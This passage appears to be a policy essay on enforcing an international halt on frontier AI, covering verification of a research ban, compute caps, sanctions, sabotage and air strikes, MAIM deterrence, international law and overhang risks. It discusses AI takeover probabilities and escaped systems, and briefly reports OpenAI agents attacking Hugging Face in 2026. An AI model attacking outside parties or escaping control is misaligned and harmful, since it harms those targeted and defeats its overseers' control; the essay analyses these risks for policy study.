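MIRI's draft would ban some research as well as limit chips. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI lists 28 methods governments could use to check that the research ban is being kept, though a few of them prevent violations without detecting them. He does not say exactly which research to forbid.

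| What the methods cover | Number | Examples | Intrusiveness | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Low for whistleblowers, high for searches and stings | Research needs few chips and leaves few traces |
| Declared organizations | 12 | Automated review of code, resident auditors, monitoring of work devices | High, with daily supervision of staff | Secret groups do not declare themselves |
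| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training methods, scanning of what users ask AI models | High unless machines do the reading | No coverage of hidden chips |
| Spread of knowledge and tools | 3 | Protection of algorithms, limits on AI that can do research | Restricts products and publication | Ideas are small and easy to pass on |

A study of the methods used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, found that about half took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100 chips provide. This is Scher's most worrying figure, because the researchers who developed those methods could have worked within MIRI's 16-chip limit, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

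Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a group doing secret research would eventually want a bigger cluster to test its discoveries. If inspectors monitor the big clusters and review the code of every training run there, they can look for methods that nobody has published or declared. Scher considers this one of the most useful checks. An automated reviewer could report a suspicious method without showing the rest of the code to a human, but its developers would have to make sure nobody could trick it.

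#### People who know

Whistleblowers and interviews require almost no new technology. A whistleblower programme needs a secure way to report and protection for those who use it, and should preferably offer a reward. The US financial regulator pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers in dictatorships and their families. In interviews, inspectors would ask researchers what they had worked on since the ban and compare their answers. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to question staff at the sites they visit. Lie detectors could prompt further enquiries, but scientists have not established that they are reliable.

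If each member of a secret project had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in any year, a project with 200 people would have an 87% chance of exposure within a year, and one with 20 people would have an 18% chance. In practice, members' decisions to report are not independent, because a government chooses loyal people and threatens all of them. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built a secret weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff. The convention had no inspections, and Western governments learned the programme's true extent only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

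Some other methods would make AI companies resemble weapons laboratories. Researchers might have to work in secure rooms without their phones, on computers that inspectors monitor. Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate science. A sensible agreement would therefore begin with whistleblower channels, interviews and ordinary intelligence work, which he considers ready to use now, and add closer supervision only where a laboratory could do forbidden work.

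Scher guesses that making the research illegal would reduce effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its former level, though he calls this figure speculative. The estimate also depends on people doing the work. Once AI systems can do most research, a secret project will need chips but hardly any employees, so interviews and whistleblowers will be much less useful.

### Why a fixed cap wears out

If training efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations t years from now will achieve as much as a run of g<sup>t</sup> × 10<sup>24</sup> operations today.

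| Years under a fixed cap | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 2 | 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 4 | 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> |

*What a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would be worth in today's operations.*

Estimates of the yearly improvement in efficiency differ widely. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues found that the computation needed for a given performance in language models had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement a year, with an uncertainty range of 1.8 to 5.3. Other estimates reach sixfold, and some estimates of how quickly followers can match an existing ability range from 16-fold to 60-fold a year. Some of the most important innovations bring different gains at small and large scale, so a rate measured on the largest models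 may not hold for a small hidden cluster.

To keep the best permitted models at today's level, regulators would have to lower the cap as fast as efficiency rose. If efficiency improved threefold a year, after four years the cap would be close to the level below which MIRI's draft requires no permission. If it improved sixfold a year, the cap would be about 8 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, which a single chip could complete in about three weeks. Regulators would eventually have to monitor university departments and hobbyists as well as large data centres.

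If the research ban slowed progress to a tenth of its former speed, the limit on chips would take forty years to lose the effectiveness it would otherwise lose in four. Without some way to check that the ban is being kept, the limit would probably stop working within a few years.

#### Training spread over many sites

Violators could also combine small clusters. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, then the sites exchange and average their changes. Because the sites communicate rarely, ordinary internet connections can be enough. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used this approach to train a model with 10 billion weights on up to 112 H100 chips, in groups of eight on three continents. The run took about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, six times the level at which MIRI's draft would require permission, although no group exceeded the draft's 16-chip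 limit.

Sixty-three clusters of 16 chips have as much computing power as the thousand-chip data centre. Even if slow connections halved their efficiency, the clusters could complete a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about two months. Satellites would be of little use in detecting them. Inspectors would have a better chance of noticing that one buyer controlled all the chips, or that distant sites regularly exchanged large files. An agreement should therefore count all chips under common control as one cluster, wherever they are. Limiting research into distributed training, as MIRI's draft does, would slow its spread but could not remove the methods that companies have already published.

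### Openness and secrets

Inspectors with more access can steal more secrets. A visit might reveal a company's training methods, its customers' data or a military project, and a list of declared data centres shows an enemy what to attack. But refusing inspectors is also risky, because a government that cannot tell how far its rival has got may attack out of fear.

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors were needed because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but both sides knew that inspectors might also spy. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not the results of scientific calculation. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover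 underground tests.

Later agreements limited what inspectors could see. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. They checked departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but had no general right to enter the plants. A device that records network traffic at the edge of a data centre works on the same principle. It is less reassuring because data, unlike a missile, can be carried out on a drive that fits in a pocket.

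Governments have had reason to fear that inspections would be used for spying. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members the right to demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, but no member has ever used it. Such a right may be of little use if governments consider it too provocative to exercise.

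Hashes and jointly guarded computers could ease this conflict by giving inspectors answers without revealing the underlying secrets. Daley doubts that technology can remove it, because better analysis lets inspectors learn things the other side never meant to reveal from the same harmless-looking records. A year of power readings might show when a developer started each large project, as well as that it had kept the rules. The developer would then want to hand over less, which would leave more doubt about whether it was complying.

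Researchers are working on verification methods that both the United States and China could accept. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends developing these methods in ways that both sides can trust. A government is unlikely to accept a device from its rival that it cannot inspect, however good the design. The paper also cautions that the available methods vary in maturity.

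Daley's test case is a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let a joint body monitor them, without capping what they build. If inspectors missed a run under that agreement, a government would lose some warning. Under a halt, a missed run could produce a superintelligence, so a halt requires much better verification than an agreement to share warnings, and the verification methods that work today are mostly intrusive.

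## Sanctions, sabotage and force against those who refuse

Inspectors can report a forbidden training run but cannot end it. If a private company is responsible and its government wants to stop it, police can enter the data centre and cut the power. Enforcement is harder when the government runs the project itself, shelters the company or never joined the agreement. Other states then have to change that government's mind or stop the project without its consent.

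### From diplomacy to air strikes

MIRI's draft agreement gives a member accused of cheating 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. That is quick for diplomacy, but a cheater with 10,000 modern chips could complete a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about three days. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", meaning measures such as cyber sabotage and military strikes. Scher and colleagues regard these as a last resort and, except in emergencies, want members to try milder steps first, such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

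| Measure | Time to take effect | Likely effect on a determined state | Danger of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic pressure | Days to months | Small | Low |
| Economic sanctions | Months to years | Higher costs, perhaps a bargain later | Low to moderate |
| Chip embargo | Years, if the state already has chips | Slower growth in computing power | Moderate |
| Cyber sabotage | Immediate, after long preparation | Delay until engineers repair the damage | Moderate to high |
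| Strikes on data centres | Hours to days | Loss of the site and its chips, but not of knowledge or copied weights | High, and extreme if the state has nuclear weapons |

Diplomatic pressure works best on a government that is still undecided, and it can include offers as well as complaints. MIRI's draft reserves access to AI chips for members, which might be enough to persuade a country with no chip industry to join. The same offer would do little to persuade a government that expected to win the race within a year.

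Iran's nuclear programme shows how slowly sanctions can work. The UN Security Council first imposed them in December 2006, and Iran accepted limits in July 2015 in return for relief from most of them. During those eight and a half years, Iran went from a few hundred uranium-enriching centrifuges to about 19,000. Sanctions helped to produce that deal, but an AI project could finish long before a similar one was possible. Sanctions may work better as a threat, if governments agree on them in advance and make them automatic, because a state can then weigh the penalty before it decides whether to cheat. Sanctions severe enough to change China's behaviour would also hurt the countries that imposed them, so China might doubt that they would be imposed.

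A chip embargo targets the danger more directly. Under MIRI's draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to any state outside the agreement. The draft is stricter about the machines, even for sales between members, because a chip lasts only a few years while a factory can keep producing new ones. Western countries ran a similar embargo against the Soviet bloc during the Cold War that included semiconductors.

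An embargo does little about chips a state already has. Suppose a refusing state owns 100,000 chips and a fifth of those still working fail each year. After three years it still has about 51,000, enough to complete a forbidden run in 14 hours. The embargo would therefore have to begin before the state built up its stock. It would also be weaker against China, which has its own growing chip industry.

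Embargoes can provoke the wars they are meant to prevent. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off most of Japan's oil, and in December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Today the obvious danger is a war over Taiwan. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that treating AI as a race with one winner makes a conflict between the United States and China more likely, possibly over Taiwan. If an embargo had already cut China off from Taiwanese chips, China would lose less from a war that destroyed the factories.

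Cyber sabotage can slow a project without killing anyone, and the attacker can deny it. But attackers may need months or years to gain access, and the victim will usually fix the vulnerability they used. The damage can spread to hospitals or power companies that share equipment or software with the target. Sabotage would also weaken the incident channel between Washington and Beijing, because a government known for sabotage would find it harder to convince the other that an intrusion was an accident.

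An air strike is the fastest way to disable a large data centre, but it would probably kill people who work there and interrupt every other service the site provides. Engineers elsewhere may still have copies of the model. A nuclear-armed government might also mistake the strike for the start of a larger attack.

### Force as the penalty of a treaty

People often confuse two proposals for using force. In one, states agree on a rule and on what will happen to anyone who breaks it. In the other, each state decides for itself when a rival's project has become intolerable.

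Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case for an internationally agreed rule in TIME magazine in March 2023. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* called for an end to all large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. Countries would agree on a limit on the computing power used for training, lower it as training methods improved, and track every AI chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, Yudkowsky wanted the others to fear a war between nations less than a breach of the moratorium, and to be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

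Yudkowsky wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to prevent large training runs. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* presented his proposal as a call to threaten nuclear war, but he did not propose nuclear strikes, and he later explained that he had meant conventional weapons. A conventional strike on a nuclear power could still end in nuclear war.

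A later essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, defends such a treaty by arguing that lawful force is "meant to be predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". A government that knows the rule can avoid attack by following it. MIRI's draft is intended to meet this standard. A member could act only on credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence or was about to, and its action would have to be necessary and proportionate. The member would have to state publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. It could not annex territory or overthrow the government.

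The draft is weaker on who decides whether an attack is justified. The attacking state would judge the evidence itself, and the Executive Council would review the attack only afterwards. Since the council needs consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Members would also promise not to treat a measured attack as a provocation or retaliate for it, but a government that had just lost a data centre would find this promise hard to keep.

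States that never joined the treaty are a problem for the whole approach. In a comment on the forum copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one reader objected that Yudkowsky wanted to attack countries whether or not they had signed, which goes well beyond enforcing a treaty. The objection is sound, because only members have agreed to be penalized for cheating. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its members did not bomb them when they built nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky's supporters can reply that an Indian bomb did not threaten every country on earth, while a superintelligence built anywhere would. If they are right about the danger, that may justify force against a non-member, but the non-member still would not have agreed to the penalty.

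### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The second proposal needs no treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They expect that if one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert interference and moving on to open cyberattacks and physical strikes if necessary. If every state expected this, none would make the attempt.

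The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. A nuclear power holds back because its enemy would survive a first strike and retaliate, whereas under MAIM a state attacks before its rival has attacked anyone. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that this reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept the difference but say it helps their case, because sabotage prevents a project from succeeding even if its owners never identify the attacker. They want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify.

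MAIM rests on four premises: rivals would see such a project as a threat to their survival, could detect it, could disable it, and could make their threat to disable it credible without starting a war.

#### Would rivals feel threatened?

If only one state had superintelligence, it might invent weapons that made its rivals' nuclear forces useless. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would be in danger too. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that promises would not help, because Russia, for example, would never trust an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

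The critics Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive lead when the two are only months apart. Mazarr, of the research institute RAND, expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and to advance faster in some fields than in others. A scientific discovery also takes years to become a working weapon. If so, a government may never face a moment when it must attack or surrender.

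Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead of a few months could become unbeatable in an "intelligence recursion", their term for AI systems doing research entirely by themselves. METR's finding that AI has sped up research at Anthropic makes this more plausible than it was in 2025. But the premise is about what governments believe, and the evidence on that is mixed. President Trump has said that whoever wins SI wins, which suggests that he would take a decisive Chinese lead very seriously. According to Mazarr, most reports on official thinking in China describe a gradual competition in which no moment of defeat is approaching.

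#### Could they see the project?

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states can reliably observe a rival's progress towards superintelligence. Intelligence services can count chips and photograph data centres, but better algorithms leave few outward signs. American officials said they were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that had needed far less computing than its American competitors.

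A false alarm or a missed project could be disastrous. Arnold imagines a case in which the United States discovers that China is stockpiling advanced chips, then sabotages what turns out to be a national cloud computing service. In the opposite case, American spies miss a new design and China builds superintelligence undisturbed. Either government might also spread false information about its progress. Spying adds to the tension because a country that steals a training method to gauge a rival's progress can also use the method itself.

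Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want governments to improve visibility through inspections and regular talks. They point out that security at most AI companies is lax, which makes spying easier. They add that, by most forecasts, superintelligence would arrive months or years after research is fully automated, which is long enough for a rival to notice.

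The events of 2026 support Arnold's view. Even METR, working inside Anthropic with the company's cooperation, could give only a wide range for how much research had accelerated. A foreign intelligence service, which would usually have less access, might learn that a large training run was under way but would struggle to tell whether AI had taken over the research.

#### Could they disable it?

The case that frontier AI development can be physically disrupted is fairly strong. Frontier models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. The supply of chips depends on a few companies, and protecting everything would take years and slow the developer down.

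*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) was RAND's early response to MAIM. As Mazarr restates its objection, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Destroying one site may be feasible, but the developer could move the work to another.

The two sides therefore give opposite advice on protecting data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to avoid fortifying theirs so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. Arnold notes that the original paper also favoured remote sites, where an attack would not kill civilians. Mazarr would hide, disperse and defend the data centres so that nobody could gain by attacking them. A government would take a large risk by leaving its own sites exposed in the hope that its rival would do the same.

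#### Would the threat work without war?

A threat deters only if its target knows what would trigger it, and critics say that MAIM has no clear red line. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the red line is a large fleet of AI systems designing their successors without human involvement. They add that red lines need not be exact. American generals, for example, have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit.

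The comparison is limited because everyone notices when a power grid fails, while research passes gradually from people to machines inside a company, as is already happening at leading developers. If the red line is full automation, rivals may have little time to respond once a developer crosses it. David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft, fears they would have only days or weeks. Any earlier line might forbid work that American companies already do every day.

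A second difficulty is that sabotage may not hurt enough to deter anyone. Rehman and colleagues point out that a state which gives up its project loses the project, and so does a state whose rivals destroy it. It might as well try. Let V be the value of success, s the chance that sabotage succeeds, and K whatever else the state loses if it does, such as its data centres. Racing is then worth

(1 − s)V − sK,

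compared with zero for stopping. If V is 100 and sabotage works nine times out of ten, a further loss of just over 11 is enough to deter the state. If sabotage works half the time, the further loss has to exceed 100. Deterrence therefore needs either very reliable sabotage or a penalty far beyond the project, and the second looks much more like war.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would be useful even if a state kept racing. The state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might choose safer methods to avoid an attack. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know its intentions.

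Rehman and colleagues expect a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watches the other almost to the point of paranoia. They also call threats of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and that sabotage is self-defence. They argue that critics are really complaining about the race itself. The Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* offers some support for this, citing a game-theoretic paper in which Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman concluded that a race to superintelligence would raise the risk of great-power war and defeat its own purpose.

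### Whether the standoff could be stable

Some critics go further and argue that MAIM has no stable equilibrium, that is, no pair of choices that neither side would want to change. A simple game with invented payoffs shows when the critics are right. One state chooses whether to hold back or race, and its rival chooses whether to wait or sabotage. Each cell gives the first state's payoff, then its rival's.

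| | Rival waits | Rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **State races** | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) deters the state from racing if the rival can see what the state is doing before deciding whether to sabotage it. The rival then sabotages the state only if it races, so the state gets a payoff of 3 for holding back and 0 for racing.

If the rival cannot see whether the state is racing, no fixed pair of choices is stable. The state races if it expects the rival to wait, but the rival prefers sabotage if the state races. The state then prefers to hold back, and if it does, the rival prefers to wait. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random. With these numbers, the state races half the time and the rival chooses sabotage two thirds of the time, so in a third of all cases the rival sabotages a state that held back.

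A larger prize makes this worse. If racing unopposed is worth 50 instead of 5, the rival has to attack about 98% of the time to keep the state from always racing, and nearly half of all cases end in an attack on a state that had done nothing. Hendrycks and Khoja are therefore right if governments can observe one another, but otherwise the critics are, so better inspection would help MAIM more than better weapons would.

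### The decision to attack

A government that suspects a dangerous project has to decide how sure it must be. Let c be its credence, or degree of belief, that the project will cause a disaster unless someone stops it. Let s be the chance that an attack succeeds and L the loss it would avoid. The attack itself costs S, and it carries a chance w of a war that would cost W. Attacking is better than doing nothing when

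c × s × L > S + w × W.

Suppose the loss is 100, sabotage has a downside of 2, and there is a 10% risk of a war with a downside of 80. The right-hand side is then 2 + 8 = 10. If success is certain, the government should attack once its credence passes 10%. If the chance of success is 50%, its credence must pass 20%.

| Risk of war | Credence needed if success is certain | Credence needed at even odds |
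|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 30% | 26% | 52% |
| 60% | 50% | 100% |

The risk of war matters far more than the price of the sabotage. That risk may be low if the target is a small country, but with a nuclear power it could be high enough to rule out an attack, even if the government considering it is certain that the project is dangerous.

These thresholds are low compared with what intelligence can establish. If spy agencies were as accurate as the evaluators in the earlier example about warnings, and dangerous projects were just as rare, a project that set off one alarm would have a 7.5% chance of being dangerous, which is too low to prompt an attack. A second alarm based largely on the same information might raise the chance to 13%. A government sure of success would attack at that point, and about seven times in eight the project would not be dangerous.

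The estimate of the loss is just as important. A government that puts it at 1,000 instead of 100, because it expects superintelligence to kill everyone, needs to be only 1% confident of the danger to justify an attack. This is the reasoning behind Yudkowsky's article. It is consistent, but it also means that a sincere government could start a war on very thin evidence. If the rival can rebuild, an attack avoids only part of the loss. If that part is worth 20, the government needs to be 50% confident of the danger, even when the attack is certain to succeed. If the attack is as likely to fail as to succeed, the government should not attack even if it is sure of the danger.

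The formula also leaves out the option to wait. Suppose an attack is certain to succeed and the government puts the chance that the project is dangerous at 15%. Attacking now is worth 15 − 10 = 5. If the government can learn the truth within a month and then attack only a dangerous project, waiting is worth 0.15 × 90 = 13.5, as long as the project does not finish first. Waiting is therefore better unless the project has more than a 63% chance of finishing first. A slow project leaves time for inspectors and envoys, while a very fast one might justify an early attack. The target can make the same calculation, and Arnold fears that a state expecting an attack might strike first, which would raise the risk of war for everyone.

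### What the law allows

Trade restrictions and visa bans are mostly legal, though some may break trade agreements. The UN Charter, however, forbids states to use or threaten force against one another. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that a threat of force is unlawful if carrying it out would be. A government that openly threatened to bomb a rival's data centres might therefore break the Charter even if it never attacked. Many governments also regard a cyberattack as force if it causes destruction comparable to a bomb's. Lesser sabotage can still violate the target's sovereignty.

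The UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments and lawyers think this includes an attack that is about to happen. They usually apply a standard from a dispute over the *Caroline*, a ship that British forces destroyed in American waters in 1837. The American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Training a model is not an armed attack, and a training run that might lead to an attack in a year would not meet Webster's standard. The legal case for force would be stronger if a system had already escaped and begun to destroy another country's infrastructure, but by then a strike on the data centre might achieve little.

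MIRI's draft relies on the right of self-defence and says that the speed of the threat may require action in advance. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, and they expect norms to change as governments understand the stakes. Norms may change in this way, but most lawyers would not accept the claim now. A treaty could not settle the matter for non-members, because it binds only those who join and the UN Charter overrides any agreement that conflicts with it.

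The best legal argument for a treaty is that members could consent in advance to the use of force against them. The African Union's founding act, for example, lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide. Lawyers would still disagree about whether a government could withdraw its consent once a strike had been launched.

The Security Council can authorize sanctions or force if it finds a threat to peace. It needs nine of its 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. If the United States and China agreed, the Council might act against a small country that sheltered a banned project. It could not authorize a strike on either of them, where most frontier development takes place.

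### What Osirak and Stuxnet achieved

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. For this reason, a commenter on another copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* rejected Osirak as a precedent for lawful strikes on data centres, but thought Israel had made the right decision.

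The reactor was under international safeguards. After losing it, Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret, and the project grew from hundreds of people to thousands. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that the strike had turned a disorganized effort into a determined weapons programme. Defenders of the strike reply that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991, and might have had one if the reactor had survived. Bombing in that war and the UN inspections that followed ended the programme.

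Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that the United States and Israel reportedly built together, damaged Iran's centrifuges around 2010. Outside analysts estimated that Iran lost about 1,000 of roughly 9,000. Iran replaced them within months and went on to install many more, and estimates of the delay range from almost nothing to about two years. Stuxnet also spread to tens of thousands of computers in other countries. It did not start a war, perhaps because Iran did not at first know it was under attack. Secrecy helped the sabotage, but an attack that Iran had not noticed could not deter it.

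Open strikes have been more dangerous. Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base, and the fighting lasted 12 days. Iran then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer confirm where its most highly enriched uranium was. Hendrycks and Khoja fairly compare MAIM to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme, but that campaign left inspectors knowing much less about the programme.

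Strikes sometimes end a programme. Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in September 2007, and Syria did not retaliate or rebuild it. But Syria was poor and had relied on North Korean help. Iraq and Iran had the money and engineers to start again, and the United States and China have far more of both.

After an attack, a frontier AI project would in some ways recover faster than a nuclear one, because its engineers could load a saved copy of the model onto other chips and resume within days. But recovery might take years if the attack had destroyed most of the country's chips and an embargo prevented it from buying more. Strikes and embargoes would therefore be much more effective together than separately.

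Bombing declared sites could also undermine inspection. After losing its declared site at Osirak, Iraq rebuilt its programme at undeclared ones. If governments saw a rival bomb a declared data centre, they would have a strong reason to hide the next one they built. A coalition could reduce this danger by promising never to attack a site that admitted inspectors and followed the rules.

### Resilience instead of threats

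MIRI and RAND both reject a world governed by threats of sabotage, for almost opposite reasons. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers four possible futures, including one that resembles MAIM, and judges that all but an internationally agreed halt carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. MIRI accepts force only in support of a common rule.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, though he admits that neither would fully trust the promise. Each would also watch the other closely, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and strengthen its power grids, computer networks and emergency services. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a similar approach, which aims to deter conflict without disrupting American progress in AI.

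These measures would reduce the temptation to strike first, and most would be worthwhile even if superintelligence never arrived. They suit a world in which AI advances gradually and its makers keep control of it, but they would not slow the arrival of superintelligence and would be little help against one that had escaped control. Dispersed and hardened data centres would also be harder to shut down if governments later agreed on a halt. A government that wants to keep the option of a halt should protect its hospitals and power stations first, and leave its largest training sites where inspectors can find them.

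## What a halt would cost and whom it would empower

A halt could do more harm than good even if governments managed to enforce it without a war. The argument in its favour has four premises:

1. The chance that superintelligence would cause a catastrophe is substantial.
2. More time would lower that chance.
3. Governments can make a halt hold.
4. The halt would cost less than the risk it removes.

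The argument for a halt fails if any of its premises is false. One premise is that a halt would hold. That depends on inspection and enforcement, which work much better on large data centres than on small clusters or ideas. The other premises depend on how dangerous superintelligence is, what researchers could learn during a halt, and what people would lose in the meantime.

### How large the danger is

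In a worked example, the AI Futures Project put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if American companies went at full speed from AI that writes all their software to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. With strict regulation, the figure fell to about 40%. Amodei puts the chance that AI's future goes very badly at 25%. The best objection to stopping an industry because of these estimates is that they are guesses, since no superintelligence has ever existed and forecasters have no past cases to check them against.

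Supporters of a halt reply that a government cannot treat the risk as zero just because it doesn't know how large the risk is. If it thinks 1%, 10% and 50% are equally likely, its average estimate is about 20%. Most of that average comes from the 50% figure, though, so the government needs evidence that 50% is as likely as 1%. Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, offered some in the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026. He argued that developers cannot explain most of what happens inside their models, and cited Amodei's own estimate that people understand perhaps 3% of it.

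Amodei objects to the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because he thinks the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern the technology. If care can make the danger very small, a halt is only one way to reduce it. Miotti answers that the least careful developer may decide the outcome. Even if one scientist discovered how to control superintelligence, another company or country could build it without using the discovery.

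### Whether time would help

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models what a delay could achieve. In his model, a system is dangerous for as long as it runs, and training a more capable one adds further danger. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both. If H is the total danger accumulated over the period,

P(catastrophe) = 1 − e<sup>−H</sup>.

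Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's 75% chance of catastrophe, which corresponds to an H of about 1.39. A developer that puts all its chips into safety research halves the danger every 2.9 months. If it does so for a year and then develops at the usual pace, the chance of catastrophe falls to 9%.

That result depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan fitted the figure to the AI Futures Project's judgements. If safety research produced nothing, some slowdowns would raise the chance of catastrophe, because dangerous systems would run for longer before development was complete. Limiting the share of chips used for research would raise it by 5.4 percentage points, and making researchers use older models by 16.8.

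#### Stored-up chips and ideas

The strongest objection to the second premise is that progress could be more sudden after a halt than without one. During a halt, factories may keep making chips and researchers may keep finding better methods. When the halt ends, a developer could use all these chips and methods at once. People in the field call this stock of unused resources an overhang.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates how much faster a runaway burst of AI research could be if one proposed pause collapsed. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a recommended scenario known as Plan A, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Software progress pauses, but the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the plan's own estimate, each tenfold increase would make the burst about five times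 as fast. A burst that would have taken a year without the added computing power would take 15 days if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about 14 hours if it collapsed in 2040.

A government that broke the deal could also adopt every method banned under it. Each country would know this about the others and so would have a reason to cheat first.

Faster progress can be safer in Gan's model, which assumes that doubling the speed of progress only doubles the danger of each month's training. Even if researchers learn nothing, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the developer resumes with more chips and spends less time at each dangerous level. A pause that begins more than 12.8 months into the 18-month period raises the risk, since a dangerous model is already running. But doubling the speed would more than double the monthly danger if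 people make more mistakes when they have less time to notice them.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI took 23 days after its June alert to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A 15-day burst would have ended by then.

Defenders of a halt can reply that if it ends by agreement, governments can raise the limits in steps rather than release all the stored chips at once. The overhang is most dangerous when a halt collapses. Extra chips can also supply the computing power that safer methods need. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a forum post, gives the example of a verified slowdown in which developers ban models that reason in a form people cannot read, and use more computing power to reach the same ability with models whose reasoning is readable.

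Forethought would instead start by banning new chip factories and data centres while software improves slowly. Governments could add chips later if that proved safer, but would find it very hard to destroy chips they had already paid for. The disadvantage is that better software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. MIRI's draft restricts research on training methods but lets monitored factories keep producing chips, so it would prevent only part of the overhang.

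How much this matters depends on how great the danger would be without a halt. If extinction is already 99% likely, a faster burst of progress can hardly make things worse. But if it is 10% likely because a chip shortage would have kept progress slow, the overhang could create the explosion that the halt was meant to prevent.

### The deaths that superintelligence might prevent

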